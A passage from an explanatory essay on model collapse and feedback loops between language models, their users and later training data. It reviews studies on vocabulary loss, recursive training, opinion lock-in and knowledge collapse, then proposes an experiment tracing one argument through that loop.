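Riis's result is about words, and chance alone should eliminate arguments less easily. Two essays can share part of an argument. An LLM may also produce an argument that appears in none of its training essays, whereas Riis's basic model can never generate a word absent from its training data.

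Bias can speed up the loss of rarer word forms. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems disproportionately translated the English "president" as the masculine French "président". When the researchers repeatedly trained systems on machine translations, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared. Chance alone doesn't explain this, because the systems were biased toward the common form.

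Scientific writing shows no sign yet of a shrinking vocabulary. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026), Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues analyzed preprint abstracts from 2010 to 2025. Vocabulary grew faster after 2023 than expected from the earlier trend, and the most common words changed more from year to year. Part of the growth may come from the number of abstracts, since larger collections contain more distinct words. People choose what goes into these abstracts, and their choices could easily outweigh any random loss of words.

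### What publishers select

The way editors, search engines and filters select texts can worsen the loss of variety or prevent it. Riis studies this with n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the few words before it. A model that uses only the previous two words can write a plausible phrase, but it can't write a letter that introduces the cost of Sunday opening in the first paragraph and discusses it as planned in the fourth.

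If publishers pass on whatever the models generate, the public text gradually loses any structure that a model with a short memory can't reproduce. Riis calls such text shallow, because looking further back no longer helps to predict the next word. Longer structure can survive if publishers instead reward correctness, quality or novelty. A newspaper that prints letters because they sound typical would make public text shallower, while one that checks whether each letter answers the objection it responds to would help longer structure survive.

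The second result assumes that the publishers' standard requires structure the short-memory model can't produce. It therefore proves that selection can preserve depth, but not that real editors or search engines select this way. If they rely on evaluators that prefer common arguments, selection could remove rare arguments faster than chance would.

Even good selection can leave out useful information. Riis points out that publishing only finished proofs makes it easier to learn what a proof looks like but harder to learn how to find one. Published arguments have the same problem. A letter to the editor rarely mentions the reasons its writer considered and rejected, so a later model's training data includes the conclusion but not the weighing that led to it.

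Modern LLMs, like n-gram models, learn the probabilities of the text they train on, and publishers' choices change those probabilities. But Riis does not claim that LLMs behave like n-gram models. LLMs can use thousands of preceding words, can generalize from similar passages, and go through preference training. Riis's theorems include none of this, so they don't show how quickly an argument would disappear from an LLM, or whether it would disappear at all.

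### Model collapse and the reply

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term "model collapse" in a 2024 *Nature* article. They found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output gradually lost information about the original human data, starting with rare content. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the human data instead of replacing it.

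Riis's formula shows why keeping old data helps so much. It implies that one round adds a variance of α²μ(1 − μ)/M to a word's share. If each round replaces everything, α is always 1 and the variance keeps accumulating. If each round instead adds a batch as large as the original corpus and nobody deletes anything, the new batch is a shrinking share of the corpus, so α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. The total added variance is then at most 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64, times the variance from a single complete replacement, however many rounds there are.

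Keeping human data protects less fully against bias than against chance. Suppose each model writes a rare argument only half as often as the argument appears in its training corpus. If each model's essays replace the previous corpus, an argument that starts in one essay in 1,000 falls to one in 512,000 after nine rounds. If developers keep all the earlier essays too, it falls to about one in 2,800, which is still a loss of almost two-thirds of its share.

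### Which text changes fastest

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested which kinds of human text are most vulnerable. They trained small models further on tweets, Reddit posts or Wikipedia paragraphs and had the models generate new texts. They added these and fresh human texts to a pool, then trained the next model on a sample from the pool. Each chain ran for 20 generations.

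In one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when models supplied 1/16 of the text added in each generation. The losses were larger at 1/8 and 1/4, and leveled off at about one-half. About 5% of opinion pieces in three large American newspapers, slightly less than 1/16, were machine-written in summer 2025, while the estimate for new English webpages was about 35%. The thresholds may be quite different for a large model trained from scratch.

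The researchers then divided the human texts into 800 groups and ran two chains on each. Groups with a more varied vocabulary lost more quality and more variety of meaning. Better-written groups lost less of both, and groups that were more varied in meaning lost less quality. This is another reason not to use variety of words to measure variety of ideas. These are correlations, so some other feature of the groups could be responsible.

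When one model was trained on text from all three sites, the properties of one site's text rarely affected what happened to another's. Only three of the 21 statistically significant relationships linked different sites. If this holds for larger models, having many human-written encyclopedia articles in a corpus would do little to preserve the variety of opinion writing.

The experiment closest to argument used tweets by US senators. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced strongly partisan ones, although most tweets remained political. Collections that leaned strongly to either side became more moderate on average. A moderately left-leaning collection moved further left, and a moderately right-leaning one ended up on the left. This could happen if every collection moved toward the same mildly left-leaning position, perhaps one the models had learned before the experiment.

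The models had no preference training during these chains, so repeated training alone may make political text more neutral. But nobody chose which tweets to keep or objected to bland ones.

### Models with people in the loop

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people and the model they use learn from each other. Suppose 100 residents want to estimate how many of their library's computers are busy on Saturdays. Each makes some imperfect counts and tells a chatbot what she believes. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. A resident who treats the report as independent evidence counts her own observations twice, because the report already includes them. She then gives the chatbot a more confident belief, which it includes in its next report.

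Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's, and N − 1 the number of users. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group becomes confident in a false answer and never corrects it. Otherwise, it converges on the truth. With 100 users, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 for the group to lock in.

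This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the chatbot averages the beliefs of its 100 users, each user gets a weight of 1/100. The formula then reduces to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also assumes that users never talk to each other and never realize where the chatbot's beliefs come from.

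In a simulation, the researchers had 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano hold opinions on four topics from r/ChangeMyView and repeatedly consult an "authority", which was the same model summarizing their opinions. In every run, the group converged near one extreme, whereas the senators' tweets became more neutral, so the direction of the shift evidently depends on the setup. The simulated people received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

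Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in about 840,000 real conversations on a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of GPT. Over the long term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures suggested a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

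People may ask a new version different questions for reasons unrelated to training on earlier users' messages. It may be better at certain tasks, for example, or give answers that lead to different follow-up questions. The researchers call their findings early evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. Messages to a chatbot also show what people ask about, which is not always what they believe.

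### Knowledge collapse

Other models concern whether people still do the work that produces new knowledge. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, people in a community choose between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper AI-assisted one. With a 20% discount for AI, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as without a discount. Collapse is not inevitable in this model, though, because people can seek out unusual knowledge if they think it is worth the cost.

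Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge about one person's situation. People usually acquire both at once. A resident who wants to know when she can get a computer might count the available ones each day and post the results. If an AI agent tells her when to go, she doesn't need to count, so nobody else gets the results, including anyone writing to the council about Sunday opening.

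In one model, general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. If AI advice is accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort to learn, general knowledge can eventually disappear. Personal advice then becomes useless, because good decisions require both. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in this model.

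*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, describes the policy this implies, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That is a drastic remedy to base on a theoretical model, and the summary offers only suggestive real-world evidence, such as declining activity on the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. It also says that collapse is less likely if AI itself adds to general knowledge, or if people have to keep learning anyway, as in professions with mandatory training.

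Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and its generations never overlap. In reality, some people enjoy finding things out, and older people can teach what they learned before AI. Robbins argues that including them would change the model's main results about stability.

For public argument, losing new facts may matter more than losing old reasons. Even if a corpus preserves every argument about libraries from before 2022, a council can't use it to find out how busy the library computers were last winter.

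### Protecting later training data

One remedy is to record where text came from. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking sources because quality filters don't check them. Developers can fairly easily record the source of synthetic data they generate themselves, but for web text they depend on what publishers disclose. Even with a label such as "AI-assisted", they wouldn't know which parts of an argument came from a model.

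Without records, developers can remove pages that a detector flags. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. It removes 192 machine-written pages and about 8 human-written ones, which reduces the machine-written share from 24% to 6% (48 of the remaining 800 pages). However, the human-written pages it removes are probably those that sound most like a model.

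Another remedy is to reserve human-written text for training. Much of it is already available in the crawls Common Crawl has kept from before ChatGPT. Keeping these in the mixture takes little effort and, by the arithmetic above, prevents the worst losses. But old crawls contain no arguments about recent events, so developers would also need new text from people working without AI, such as supervised essays or, with the speakers' permission, transcripts of public meetings.

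Filtering for variety may be the best way to protect rare arguments, but it is easy to get wrong. Developers could group essays on the same question by their main argument and limit how many they take from each group, so that a common machine-written argument doesn't crowd out the others. However, Hugging Face's first attempt at deduplication shows that removing common text may leave worse text behind. An argument can be rare because only one person had the relevant experience, or because it makes no sense. Developers would need to check quality separately, preferably with an evaluator that doesn't rate arguments higher just because they are familiar.

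Using several models to generate synthetic data also helps somewhat. Tripto and colleagues found that combining models from different companies produced more varied comments, although each additional model added less variety. The machine-written comments also became repetitive faster than human ones as the number of comments grew, so a small sample can make synthetic data look more varied than it is.

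### Following one argument around the loop

None of these studies follows a single argument pattern from a model to its users, through publication and filtering, and into a later model. Graf and colleagues covered much of the second half of this path, from a comment on a webpage to a trained model, but they started with planted text and stopped before anyone had used the new model to write.

A study of the whole loop could start with 40 local questions and two equally good reasons for each. For opening a library on Sundays, the reasons might be that job-seekers need the computers and that families are free that day. A coin toss would decide which reason the first model promotes on each question. At every later stage, researchers would measure how much more often the promoted reason appears than the other. Because of the coin tosses, the expected difference would be zero if the model had no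 influence.

| Stage | What happens | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Volunteers write letters with the first model or alone | The lead in each group's letters |
| Publication | Editors who don't know the coin tosses choose letters for a test website | Whether the lead grows or shrinks |
| Filtering | The pages go through standard extraction, deduplication and quality filters | The lead in the letters that survive |
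| Training | Matched models train with and without the surviving letters | The difference in lead between the models |
| Writing again | New volunteers write with each of the later models | The difference in lead between their letters |

The strength of the loop is the final difference divided by the lead in the first group's assisted letters. If the lead is 20 points and the final difference is 2 points, the strength is 0.1. Another round would reduce the difference to about 0.2 points if nothing else changed. A strength above 1 would mean the pattern grows with each round.

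The result would depend heavily on the letters' share of the training corpus, so the researchers should try several amounts, including a realistic one. They should also train some models on letters that the first volunteers write unaided a few weeks later. If those models also favor the promoted reason, the pattern has passed through people's own habits and not just through text the first model supplied.

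A university could afford the training. Hugging Face's 192 small models took a little over 60,000 hours on graphics processors, or about 310 hours each. Training 20 models, five without the letters and five at each of three amounts, would take about 6,300 hours. Models this small write poor essays, but researchers can still compare the probabilities they assign to two endings, as Graf and colleagues did. For the last stage, researchers could continue training a larger open model that people would want to use. They would also have to block outside crawlers from the test website, or its contents could end up in someone else's training data.
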